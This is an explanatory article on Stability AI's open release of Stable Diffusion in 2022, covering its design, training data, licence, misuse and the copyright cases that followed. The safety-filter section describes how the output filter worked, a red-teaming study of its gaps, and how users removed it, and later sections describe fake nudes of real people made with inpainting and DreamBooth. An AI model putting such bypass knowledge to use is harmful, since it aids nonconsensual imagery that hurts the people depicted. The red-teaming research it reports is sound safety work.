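# Stability AI's open release of Stable Diffusion and its aftermath

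## What was released in August 2022, and with what safeguards

Stable Diffusion is a program that generates images from written descriptions. On 22 August 2022 Stability AI, a company registered in England, made it free for anyone to download and run. Stability AI had supplied the computing power, while most of the research came from CompVis, a computer vision group at Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) in Munich, and from the company Runway. Image generators of similar quality already existed, but their makers had kept them private or let the public use them only through a website. Stable Diffusion could run on a home computer, where its makers could not see how it was used. Arguments about misuse, copyright and training data followed, and were still going on in late 2026.

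People mainly downloaded a file of *weights*. A neural network is a long chain of calculations, and the weights are the numbers that determine what each calculation does. They start out random, as Mrs Justice Joanna Smith explained in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), and training adjusts them bit by bit until the network does its task well. Anyone who has the finished weights and the code can run the model or train it further on pictures they choose, which is called *fine-tuning*. Publishing the weights for anyone to download, run and alter is an *open release*. In a *hosted service*, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and the provider can filter requests and close accounts.

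### How the model turns words into a picture

During training, the program adds random noise to an image, a little at a time, until nothing recognisable is left. In LMU's *Structures in the fog* (2023), Björn Ommer, the professor who heads CompVis, compared the result to the fuzz on an unplugged television. A neural network learns to predict the noise in the noisy images. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network to predict which part is noise, removes some of it, and repeats. The developers' script did this 50 times per picture by default.

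Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, which took a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the research behind Stable Diffusion, reports that training the strongest ones took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor (GPU). The paper also points out that most of the data in a digital image describes detail nobody notices. Ommer gives the example of a meadow, where viewers care that the grass is in the right place and the right colour, but hardly at all which way each blade leans.

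So the researchers split the job in two. They first trained an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. One shrinks a picture to a compact code (the "latent"), and the other expands the code back into a picture. All the adding and removing of noise then happens on the code, which makes Stable Diffusion a *latent* diffusion model.

A picture 512 pixels wide and 512 high, with three colour values per pixel, has 786,432 numbers (512 × 512 × 3). Stable Diffusion's autoencoder divides the width and height by eight and stores four values at each remaining position, so the compressed version, called the latent, has 16,384 numbers (64 × 64 × 4), 48 times fewer. The network runs its 50 rounds on the latent, and the decoder expands the result to full size once, at the end.

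Rombach and colleagues compared reduction factors from 1 (no compression) to 32. Training was slow at factors of 1 and 2, and a factor of 32 discarded too much information to produce good images. Factors between 4 and 16 balanced training speed and image quality workably.

The words come in through CLIP, a model from the company OpenAI that turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers, so that a picture and its description lie close together. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text half, unaltered, to encode the user's description. The noise-predicting network consults that encoding at several of its layers, through a mechanism known as cross-attention. Training minimises the quantity

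$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the latent with noise added up to step $t$, $\epsilon$ is the noise that was really added, $\tau(y)$ is the encoded caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's guess, which depends on the weights $\theta$. In words: make the average squared error of the guess as small as possible.

Late in training, the developers left out the caption in 10 percent of cases so that the network also learned to work without one. When generating an image, the program compares the network's predictions with and without the user's prompt and exaggerates the difference, which makes the image match the prompt more closely.

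The 48-fold saving applies to the image being generated. The model's weights also have to fit into memory, and they took up 4.2 gigabytes, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Stability AI's announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, put the total need at 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a consumer graphics card could provide.

### The training data and the bill

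The training images came from LAION-5B, a public index compiled by LAION, a research association registered in Germany. The index consists of 5.85 billion web links to images, with captions, and doesn't include the images themselves. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) described how they built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They extracted every image that had an "alt-text", the description that web authors attach for people who cannot see the picture. They then downloaded the images and used CLIP to score how well each one matched its text. They discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs that scored below 0.26, which removed about 90 percent of some 50 billion candidates.

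Nobody could check the remainder by hand. An automatic detector marked about 3 percent as unsuitable for viewing at work, mostly pornography, and the compilers left these in with a tag so that each user could decide what to exclude. They also used CLIP to try to filter out illegal material, but warned that automated filters were "far from perfect". In 2023 outside researchers found links to child abuse images in the index. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended that people use LAION-5B only for academic research. Their paper is dated October 2022, two months after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion under a licence that allowed commercial use.

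Stable Diffusion was trained on only parts of the index. Robin Rombach of CompVis and Patrick Esser of Runway listed the training stages in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, a sheet of facts and warnings that accompanies the weights. Training began on the English-language pairs at low resolution, moved to 170 million larger images, and finished on a subset that another program had rated as attractive and probably free of watermarks. The stages for version 1.4 (v1.4), the one released in August, add up to 1,171,000 steps. At 2,048 images per step, the model processed about 2.4 billion images, many of them repeats. The developers had not removed duplicate pictures and reported "some degree of memorization" of them, meaning the model could closely reproduce certain training images.

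Training used 256 Nvidia A100 processors for a total of 150,000 processor-hours, or a little over 24 days if all of them ran continuously. CSET put the cost at roughly $600,000, or $4 per processor-hour. That figure probably covers only the training run, not salaries or earlier experiments. The 4,000 A100s mentioned in Stability AI's publicity were the whole cluster, and the run used about a sixteenth of them.

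### Who did what

CompVis had been publishing its work openly before Stability AI became involved. It put the code and weights of its first latent diffusion model online in December 2021, and an improved version in April 2022. At the London trial, both sides accepted that Stability AI had no responsibility for that model. Stable Diffusion followed from an agreement between Rombach and Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and chief executive. The High Court judge found that the agreement gave Rombach and a CompVis colleague access to computing that Stability AI obtained from Amazon. Stability AI also helped to fund LAION, so it helped pay for both the data and the training.

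Credit for the work was later disputed. Ommer told *Forbes* that Stability AI had not even known of the work when his group created it. PetaPixel's *'So Many Things Don't Add Up'* (2023) quotes him as saying, "They jumped on this wagon only later on." Mostaque replied that his company had repeatedly and publicly described itself as a collaborator, alongside the LMU group and Runway.

The announcements partly support each account. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* of 10 August, Stability AI wrote that Esser and Rombach had led the project, with support from LAION, the open research group EleutherAI and the company's own staff. In its 22 August post, which reached the wider public, it thanked the model-hosting company Hugging Face and the cloud provider CoreWeave but did not mention CompVis or Runway. Ommer's remark fits the method and the models of 2021 and early 2022 better than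 it fits the August weights, which were trained on machines that Stability AI had provided.

### From testers to the public

Stability AI released the model in quick stages. By 10 August, more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day. That day the company announced that researchers could apply for the weights, and ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* reported that just over a thousand received them. Recipients could use the weights only for research and could not share them without the authors' consent. Someone evidently shared them anyway, because the model was circulating online before its public release, according to the trade publication ActuIA.

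The public release came twelve days after the release to researchers. Esser's code update marking the change, *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, replaced the research-only terms with a permissive licence.

People could use OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the best-known image generator of that summer, only on OpenAI's computers. The company kept the weights, code and training data to itself. This control allowed it to screen the text of requests and tighten its rules quickly, and it did not allow realistic pictures of real people. Stability AI had comparable control over DreamStudio, its own hosted version of Stable Diffusion, but could not recall copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

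The developers wanted the model to be open. Companies with closed models cited the risk of pornography and fake news. Ommer answered, in the LMU profile, that if everyone followed this logic, only "a small handful of tech companies" could pursue the research. He also argued that software improves when many people can study and build on it. In a statement to the United States Congress, Stability AI (2023) stressed that open models let developers adapt the technology to new uses. Ommer and his co-authors had acknowledged risks in the 2021 paper, warning that cheap image generation would make deepfakes easier to produce and that women suffer disproportionately from them.

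### The safety filter

The main technical safeguard was a separate program that inspected each picture after the model had finished it. Javier Rando and four colleagues worked out its design from the public code, because the developers had not documented it. The filter, as Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, described it, uses the image half of CLIP to turn the picture into a list of numbers, $v$. It then compares $v$ with 17 stored lists, $c_1$ to $c_{17}$, each standing for an unwanted concept. The measure is cosine similarity,

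$$\cos(v, c_i) = \frac{v \cdot c_i}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert}$$

which approaches 1 as the two lists point in the same direction. Each concept has its own threshold, and if the picture exceeds any one of them the user gets a blank instead. Three further "special care" concepts, all of them depictions of children, work differently. A picture close to one of these does not disappear for that reason alone, but the 17 thresholds drop, so the filter becomes stricter.

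All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sexual content, so the filter did not check for violence or gore. Even for violence against children, the stricter thresholds made no difference. The filter also did not restrict realistic pictures of real people. It sometimes blocked harmless images, including 8 of 15 attempts at a picture of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but it blocked none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden. *DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) found that most diffusion models still relied on the same filter two years later.

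The developers had published the 17 lists of numbers without the words behind them. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, an addition to the model's page, natolambert wrote that this was to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The Stable Diffusion team told Rando and colleagues that it was to spare users explicit material. The researchers considered this a valid concern but thought the secrecy did more harm than good, because people building products on the model could not tell what the filter missed. They also criticized OpenAI for not disclosing exactly what its own filter blocked.

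The developers added the filter to the code only three days before the public release, so the researchers' stage had run mostly without it. The filter was also separate from the model's weights. The file listing at CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* shows the safety checker in its own folder, next to those for the text encoder, the noise-predicting network and the autoencoder. Users could run the model without it, and versions that left it out appeared within weeks. Even for users who wanted the protection, the default filter had known gaps. Rando and colleagues thought that removing sensitive pictures from the training data would probably have worked much better than any filter on the output.

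The developers' script also put an invisible watermark into each picture, to help others identify it as machine-made.

### The licence

The developers relied on licence terms to restrict uses the filter could not prevent. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) is one of a family of licences that permit free use and redistribution but forbid certain behaviour, as set out in the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*. Users may sell what they make and build products on the model, but they may not use it to break the law, exploit or harm minors, defame or harass people, or spread verifiable falsehoods in order to hurt someone. The licence also prohibits using the model to discriminate, give medical advice or predict who will commit a crime.

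Anyone who distributes the model's weights, or a fine-tuned version of them, must include the same restrictions in their own terms as an enforceable provision. This requirement also applies to anyone who offers the model as a hosted service.

It was up to the "Licensor" to enforce the licence. The copyright notice names Rombach, Esser and "contributors", and the definition of licensor also covers entities distributing the model, which would seem to include Stability AI. A company that redistributed the model could presumably also act against its own customers, under the terms it had to impose on them. A person who found a degrading picture of herself online was not a party to these agreements and would have had to rely on ordinary law. The licensor reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it is hard to see how it could do so on a computer running the model offline.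 CSET called the licence innovative but expected, for the same reason, that enforcing it "could be a struggle".

### The model card and the announcement

The model card was the most cautious of the three. Rombach and Esser wrote that the model "is intended for research purposes only", although they counted making art and educational tools as research uses. Because LAION-5B contained adult material, they judged the model unfit for use in products "without additional safety mechanisms and considerations". They also listed kinds of misuse, including many that the filter did not check for and the licence did not forbid by name.

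| Kind of picture | Safety filter | Licence | Model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sex | Withheld above a threshold | No specific ban | Misuse if viewers have not consented |
| Violence and gore | No check | No specific ban | Misuse if "egregious" |
| Real people | No check | Ban on defamation and harassment | Misuse to impersonate without consent |
| Minors | Stricter threshold for sexual content | Ban on exploitation and harm | No separate entry |

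The card had no legal force of its own, and the licence overrode it on the main point by allowing commercial use. In the notes released with the code, Esser acknowledged that the licence permitted commercial use, but called the weights "research artifacts" and advised against building services or products on them without further safeguards.

Stability AI, by contrast, had already promised a tool for "billions of people", and in its post of 22 August it presented the permission for commercial use as a feature of the release. It described the filter as removing outputs that "may not be desired by the model user", with settings that people could readily adjust. Such a filter is for the user's comfort rather than for the protection of the people in the pictures. Stability AI did not advise against use in products in the post, but it did ask readers to act ethically and legally, and to read the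 model card carefully for the model's limitations.

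## Misuse, the dispute over openness and the filtered versions, August to December 2022

Two days after the release, Reddit banned three forums devoted to sexual images made with Stable Diffusion. Baio (2022), in *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art*, presumed that the cause was an influx of fake nudes of famous women. The inference was sound, because Reddit's notice referred to its rule against sharing intimate pictures without consent. In September, Representative Anna Eshoo wrote that people had posted in chat rooms generated photographs of badly beaten Asian women. She also cited reports of pornography on the message board 4chan, some of it depicting real people.

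Making such a picture took little skill. The artist Denis Shiryaev faked a nude from an ordinary photograph to warn people how easy it was, according to The Decoder's *Undressed by a prompt*. He used inpainting, in which the user clears part of a picture and the program fills the gap. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out that users could also teach the model to depict a particular person from three to five photographs, without knowing how to program, by using a fine-tuning method called DreamBooth.

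Nobody could say how many such pictures existed. A company running a hosted service can record what its customers request, but a picture made on a home computer became known only if someone shared it. Eshoo conceded that the extent was "unknowable", but thought it probable that users had made pornographic images of real children and that a market for such images had formed. She offered no evidence for this in September 2022, and the main investigations came later.

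Later researchers could count only what people had published. *Deepfakes on Demand* examined the names, descriptions and tags of thousands of models on two public sharing sites and found that 96 percent of the models built to imitate real people targeted women. This figure does not show how many pictures anyone produced with them.

### Eshoo's letter and the replies

Eshoo, a California Democrat and a leader of the AI Caucus in Congress, had written to the National Security Advisor and the White House science office. She argued that the misuse was predictable, that Stability AI had done nothing discernible to prevent it, and that anyone could get round the filter. She urged the government to use any power it had, including export controls, to address "unsafe" releases. But she praised Stability AI's overall aim of democratising AI, and had sponsored legislation to plan a national research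 cloud where more people could build and test AI systems.

Mostaque defended open release in interviews. Ryan Khurana replied to the letter directly on 10 October, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). Khurana was chief of staff at WOMBO.ai, a generative AI company, and so had a commercial interest in the outcome.

Eshoo had good reason to say the misuse was foreseeable. Four days before the release, ETCentric had relayed TechCrunch's warnings about fake pictures of public figures and about "bad actors" retraining the model. Eshoo also cited a message in which Mostaque told users of the chat service Discord to make "NSFW" (not safe for work) or offensive images on their own graphics processors once the model was out. He then told them which processors would work. She read this as instructions for misuse. That reading is harsh,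 since much offensive material is legal and he may have wanted to keep it off the company's machines, but he clearly expected people to make it.

Mostaque hardly disputed the point. He told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, whose piece the Taipei Times reprinted, that 99 percent of users would have good intentions. This was a guess, and even if it was right, 10,000 of every million users would lack good intentions.

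Mostaque's main answer was that fakes were coming anyway and that people would learn to distrust pictures. The first claim had some merit. Other companies had comparable models, CompVis had already published earlier ones, and Olson agreed that someone else would have released one if Stability AI had not. Casper and colleagues also thought such tools were probably inevitable, but "not this soon", and argued that delay gives regulation and safety work a better chance of keeping up. Mostaque's argument works only if the release date made no difference, and he did not show that. Distrust also does not help against every kind of harm. It may protect people from a fake photograph of Parliament on fire, like the one Olson made, but a woman whose colleagues pass round a fake nude of her suffers even if they all know it is fake.

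Eshoo overstated when she wrote that Stability AI took "no discernable steps" against misuse. She mentioned the licence and the filter in the same letter, and Stability AI had presented both in August as part of a "safe and ethical release". Mostaque also told Olson that several thousand developers and supporters had discussed on Discord when it would be safe to release the model.

The more convincing version of the complaint is that the steps were weak. Casper and colleagues called them mostly ineffective and compared them with ten measures OpenAI had taken with DALL-E 2. They knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive pictures from DALL-E 2. Several of OpenAI's measures, such as screening requests and suspending users, require a hosted service. But OpenAI had also removed offensive pictures from the training data and brought in outsiders to look for problems, and a company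 planning an open release can do both.

Even on DreamStudio, the hosted service it controlled, Stability AI set different limits from those on DALL-E 2. Stern (2022), in *Ask an AI Art Generator for Any Image*, found that DreamStudio blurred some images when she tried to make explicit ones. But it produced a picture of Elon Musk, which DALL-E 2 refused to do, and one of a terrorist attack with deformed bodies on the ground. Mostaque saw no reason to restrict pictures of public figures, and a spokesperson said that the First Amendment protects the right to parody them.

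The First Amendment limits what the US government may prohibit, so it is a serious objection to Eshoo's request for government action. Khurana also raised it, noting that it protects many kinds of offensive and pornographic speech. It is a weaker defence of the company's own choices, because a company can lawfully restrict its product much further than the government could. A right to parody politicians also does little to justify sexual fakes of private individuals.

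Nobody disputed that users could remove the filter. Khurana saw the open code that allowed this as an advantage, since outsiders had used it to rebuild many of DALL-E 2's features at much lower cost. Such work could be fast. Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* records that an open version of DreamBooth appeared in 12 days, and that its system requirements fell by 79 percent over the next 25, largely through the work of developers unconnected to the original team. The lower requirements helped harassers as well as hobbyists, and DreamBooth was one of the tools that Casper and colleagues feared most, because it made fakes of particular people easy.

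Khurana's central argument was about responsibility. Photoshop and the internet also have harmful uses, and the law generally punishes the person who misuses a general-purpose tool, unless its maker intended the harm. This principle spares the many people who do nothing wrong, but it relies on the authorities to find the wrongdoer and act. Casper and colleagues wrote that police had told victims of sexual deepfakes to simply "go offline". They also rejected the comparison with Photoshop, which requires time and skill for each fake, and likened the difference to that between a musket and an assault rifle. The weapons analogy is loaded, but a large enough drop in the time and skill required can make a rare abuse common, and Khurana did not address this.

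Casper and colleagues, on the other side, doubted that public image generators had any fundamental social benefit beyond entertainment. Their argument was also weak, because anyone who puts the benefits near zero will oppose almost any release. A reader replied that artists, game developers and interior designers were already using the tools, and that free software reaches people who cannot afford paid services.

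Eshoo's proposed remedy was the weakest part of her letter. She compared image generators to nuclear materials, which can produce both energy and atrocities, and noted that the government already used export controls on some dual-use technical data. She asked officials to investigate whether such powers could apply. But export controls restrict what leaves a country, and Stability AI was registered in England, much of the research came from Munich, and people around the world already had the weights. Controls might have slowed some later American release, but they could not have stopped an American from using v1.4 to harass another American.

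Mostaque's best argument, which he made to Olson, was that control should not lie with "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto". He gave an example in January 2023, reported in *OpenAI's actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI's Emad Mostaque* (Smith, 2023). OpenAI did not let people in Ukraine use ChatGPT, and Mostaque objected that a single provider could cut an entire country off from creative tools. OpenAI answered that conditions in some countries made access difficult and that it was working to expand it. The example shows a real danger in relying on one gatekeeper, but not that weights should be released with a filter anyone can remove. Olson also disliked the idea of monopolistic gatekeepers, but thought "democratizing" was the wrong word for what Mostaque had done, because democracy depends on governance and his model had little oversight.

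Eshoo also cited reports that Stability AI had released the model to attract funding. The company raised $101 million in October. The timing fits her suspicion, but a company that sincerely believed in openness would also have raised money on the model's success.

### Runway publishes version 1.5

In October the people behind Stable Diffusion quarrelled over the next version, v1.5, which users had been expecting for weeks. Runway put the weights on Hugging Face on 20 October, according to the date on *stable-diffusion-v1-5* (Runway, 2022).

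Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the model down. Hugging Face employee julien-c announced the request in *Report: Legal issue(s)*, writing that Stability AI described the model as "a leak of their IP". He flagged the page as disputed, said that Hugging Face was waiting for a formal legal request, and invited both companies to explain themselves publicly.

Runway's chief executive, signing as Cris, replied in the same thread. He denied any breach, described v1.5 as a continuation of the research that Esser and Robin Rombach had published, and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". According to a user who posted later, Mostaque had said on Discord that Stability AI had reversed its request. The model had stayed online, and the Hugging Face employee then closed the thread, confirming that Stability AI's lawyers had withdrawn the request.

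Stability AI also objected on safety grounds. Daniel Jeffries, its chief information officer, wrote in a blog post during the dispute that the company had deliberately held v1.5 back because regulators and the public wanted it to do more to prevent illegal and harmful uses. Some users in the thread blamed Eshoo. Her letter may well have contributed, but the complaint to Hugging Face was about property. The two explanations are compatible, since Stability AI could have wanted to delay the model for safety and also resented a partner for publishing it first.

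One user argued that Stability AI had no case because v1.5 was built on earlier versions whose licence let anyone share derivatives. The licence favoured openness, but it may not have settled which partner could publish a new version trained on Stability AI's machines. Stability AI dropped the matter before it reached a court.

Mercury's *Emad Mostaque, unleashing AI* (2022), published in December, treats the takedown request as a rumour that later screenshots had disproved. Hugging Face's notice is more reliable, because Hugging Face received the request and recorded both its arrival and its withdrawal. Who had released v1.5 mattered more after investigators tied the model to child abuse imagery, and in 2024 Stability AI gave its own account of the release.

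### Version 2.0 and the filtered training data

In late November Stability AI released v2.0. Its developers again trained the model on part of LAION-5B, but first used LAION's automatic detector to remove adult images, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. They also replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP, which LAION had developed with Stability AI's support.

Mostaque explained the filtering in a Discord message quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." An image generator can combine things it has learned separately, such as an astronaut and a horse. If it has learned what children and pornography look like, a user can ask for both at once. A hosted service can try to block such requests, but the publisher of an open model cannot, so it has to remove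 one or the other, and Mostaque chose to remove the pornography.

This was a good argument, and it applied equally to v1.4, which Stability AI had released three months earlier with both kinds of content in the training data. Mostaque had moved closer to Eshoo's view that a removable filter was not enough, although he still defended open release.

Many users were angry, and some accused the company of censorship. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for an unrestricted model. In the October thread, users had already predicted that filtering would damage more than the model's ability to produce pornography. They argued that an artist has to know the body to draw clothes on it, and that nudes have a long history in art. Mostaque answered that people could add such material back by fine-tuning, and that no critic had explained why an open model should contain both children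 and pornography.

Users also found that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a fantasy artist popular in prompts, no longer had the desired effect. Many suspected that Stability AI had removed artists from the data. Mostaque denied it and pointed to the new text encoder. OpenAI had trained CLIP on undisclosed data that he said contained "loads of celebrities and artists", while LAION's data had far fewer. His explanation is technically plausible, because the encoder may link an artist's name only weakly to pictures that are still in the training set. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume that the company also wanted to avoid lawsuits, a subject Mostaque was reportedly less keen to discuss.

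The predictions about anatomy proved partly right. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder to generate people. The detector gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. For v2.0 the developers used a cut-off of 0.1, which Stability AI's *stable diffusion 2 1* describes as "conservative", so a harmless beach photograph that scored 0.3 would have been removed.

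For v2.1 the developers continued training from v2.0 and loosened the filter. They ran 55,000 more steps at the old cut-off and then 155,000 at 0.98, according to *stable diffusion v1 vs v2*, an outside writer's comparison. It concluded that the company had "basically" turned the filter off for those last steps. Stability AI maintained that the filter still removed adult content and merely made fewer mistakes. The fairer description depends on how the detector's scores were distributed. If it gave nearly all pornography more than 0.98, the filter still caught it, but a picture that scored 0.9 now entered the training data. The loosely filtered steps made up about 8 percent of the model's total training.

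### Two kinds of filter, and the copies already in circulation

The filter shipped with v1.4 only checked finished pictures, so a user who deleted it immediately had the full model. Filtering the training data changes what the weights can produce, so it cannot be switched off. To restore the missing ability, a user has to collect pictures and fine-tune the model, or find a version that somebody else has fine-tuned. The quick spread of DreamBooth showed that this takes only a little more effort than deleting a filter.

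Mistakes also do more harm with a data filter. Wrongly discarding millions of photographs of people makes the model worse at drawing people for everyone, as happened with v2.0, whereas a user whose picture is wrongly blocked by an output filter loses only that picture and can try again. The two methods can work together, since each may catch what the other misses, but Stability AI may not have combined them by default. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a discussion on the fast.ai forum, a user who wanted the output check for a picture-posting bot reported that it seemed to be off and that there were no instructions for restoring it.

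Neither kind of filter could affect the copies of v1.4 and v1.5 that people already had. Users who disliked v2.0 could stay with the older models, and the licence had granted them irrevocable rights to do so. Common Sense Media's review *Stable Diffusion*, written after a further update in July 2023, still listed using older versions as a way round the new protections. Runway removed its v1.5 page around August 2024, according to a notice by the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai. Another user, ZXC172, uploaded the model again in *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*.

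## The copyright and trade mark cases, 2023 to 2026

Two lawsuits over the pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data began in January 2023. Three artists brought a class action in California against Stability AI and two other companies, and the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London. Most of the argument since then has been about whether the developers broke copyright law by copying pictures to train the model, and whether the finished weights are themselves an unlawful copy of those pictures.

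Liability for unlawful training falls on whoever did it, under the law of the country where they did it. But if the weights are an unlawful copy, anyone who shares them could be liable too. Whether the weights are an unlawful copy is therefore the more threatening question for an open release, and the answer depends partly on how much of the training data remains in them.

### How much the model memorised

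The model card had mentioned some memorisation but gave no figure. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues measured it in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They picked the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in the training data and had Stable Diffusion generate 500 images from each one's caption, 175 million in total. A caption normally gives a different picture each time, so the researchers looked for captions that kept producing nearly the same one and compared the results with the originals. They found 94 near-identical copies by a strict pixel-by-pixel measure, and 109 after also checking by eye.

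That is about one in 3,200, even among the pictures most likely to be memorised. The rate across the whole training set is probably much lower. But the researchers counted only near-exact copies and tried only the original captions, so they will have missed some.

According to the High Court of Justice, the expert witnesses in Getty's London case accepted that Stable Diffusion can produce near-identical copies of training images, and pictures partly derived from one. They thought the main cause was repetition during training, and noted that the images Carlini's team recovered had between 200 and 3,000 duplicates.

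One of them, Professor Brox, also explained why the model cannot have memorised all of LAION-5B. The dataset's pictures take up about 220 terabytes, while the file of weights he examined was 3.44 gigabytes, or less than one byte per picture. A file that size could still easily hold a few hundred pictures.

### Was it unlawful to copy pictures for training?

Training on LAION-5B required downloading the images it links to. Stability AI confirmed that the process saved a copy of each image on Amazon's servers and made temporary copies in the graphics processors' memory. It also accepted that at least some of the images came from Getty's websites. A claim about training therefore doesn't require evidence of memorisation, because the same copying takes place whether or not the model memorises any images.

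Getty's training claim in London was hard to sustain because English copyright law covers copying in the United Kingdom, and the Amazon machines used to train Stable Diffusion were elsewhere. Getty pursued the claim at trial in June 2025 but dropped it shortly before closing submissions, acknowledging that it had no evidence of any training in the country.

Getty also dropped two other claims at the same time. One was that images generated by the model copied Getty's. Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced them, so Getty already had most of what it could have won, though the block presumably did not affect downloaded copies of the model. The other claim, over Getty's rights in its database, depended on the other two.

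The English courts have not decided whether training on copyrighted pictures is lawful. In December 2025 the trial judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, dismissed Getty's abandoned claims. To make clear that the court had not ruled on the question, she had the order record that Getty had pursued the claims until closing submissions and then dropped them.

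The question is still open in California, where the claimants say the training took place in the United States. In the artists' case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the first complaint in October 2023 but allowed the artists to amend it. He let the illustrator Sarah Andersen proceed immediately with one claim, that Stability AI had copied her work for training. The other two artists had not registered their copyrights, which US law requires before most such suits.

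A likely defence is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Memorisation could matter to that defence, because a program that can produce a near copy of a photograph competes with the photographer more directly than one that has only learned what photographs look like. But 109 pictures, most of them presumably by people outside the case, would give a class of artists little support. Their stronger market argument may be that the model can supply new pictures in place of theirs, which it can do without memorisation.

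Orrick is scheduled to hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether he can decide any of it without a trial. He had planned the hearing for February 2027 but postponed it in September 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). It was the second extension of the year, and he wrote that he did not expect to grant another. He has not set a trial date. The case now covers copyright claims against Stability AI, Runway, Midjourney (which runs a rival image generator) and the art-sharing site DeviantArt, and a trade mark claim against Midjourney alone.

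Getty is also suing in the United States. It first sued in Delaware, then dropped that case and refiled in the Northern District of California, the law firm Mills & Reeve reported. Getty's American claim alleges that the training happened in the United States, so it avoids the problem of location that defeated the London claim. In 2026 the car photography company Evox Productions sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt in California. It alleges that they trained on at least 100,000 of its photographs, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

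### Are the weights themselves a copy?

Without the training claim, Getty's copyright case in London rested on *secondary infringement*. British law treats making an unlawful copy and dealing in one as separate wrongs, so a trader who knowingly imports pirated discs can be liable even if someone else made them abroad. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 applies this rule on dealing to any "article" that is an "infringing copy", including an imported article if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright.

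Developers had trained Stable Diffusion abroad by copying Getty's photographs. Getty relied on the words "would have" in the statute to get round this problem. It argued that the same training would have infringed its copyright if done in Britain, so the weights were an infringing copy that was imported whenever somebody in Britain downloaded them.

Stability AI first replied that an "article" has to be a physical object, which a download is not. The judge disagreed, because Parliament had defined copying to include storage "in any medium by electronic means", and she saw no reason to exclude cloud storage merely because it did not exist in 1988. If only physical objects counted, authors would have no protection against people who dealt in copies electronically.

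But Stability AI won on its second point, that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Both sides relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case in which the judge ruled that a memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held copied data. Getty stressed his remark that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made", and that it need not stay a copy afterwards. Smith answered that the chip had contained a copy, however briefly, but that the weights never had. In her view, training on Getty's pictures changed the weights, but they held only patterns and features at the end.

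The judge did not have to decide what follows when a model has memorised a picture, because Getty did not claim that the weights stored any of its photographs and the court had no evidence that the model had memorised one. The owner of one of Carlini's 109 memorised pictures could argue that the weights contain that picture in coded form, since the model reliably reproduces it when given the right caption. Even if that argument succeeded, it would help only the owners of memorised pictures, because it would not make the weights a copy of everything in the training data.

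A week after the London judgment, a court in Munich accepted a similar argument against OpenAI, holding that language models that had memorised song lyrics contained reproductions of them. OpenAI said it intended to appeal. The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the Munich court had evidence of memorisation and the London court did not.

The artists suing in California argue that the model is itself a copy. In October 2023 Judge Orrick found their account unclear and told them to explain what they meant by "compressed copies" of the training images. They filed a new complaint with more claimants, including Greg Rutkowski, whose name had been popular in prompts. In August 2024 the judge allowed the theory to proceed. He reasoned that a work present in the model as a mathematical representation could still count as a copy, at least for the purposes of a complaint.

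Orrick also let the artists argue that Stability AI had encouraged others to infringe. Part of the support came from Mostaque, who had said as chief executive that the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. That description of the technology was wrong, as Brox's arithmetic shows. At this stage an American judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a claim, so Orrick has not found that the weights contain anybody's pictures. The artists still have to prove it, and they will need evidence that the model memorised their own work.

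### The London appeal

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She explained that this was a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers could differ, and that no court had considered it for an AI model before. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

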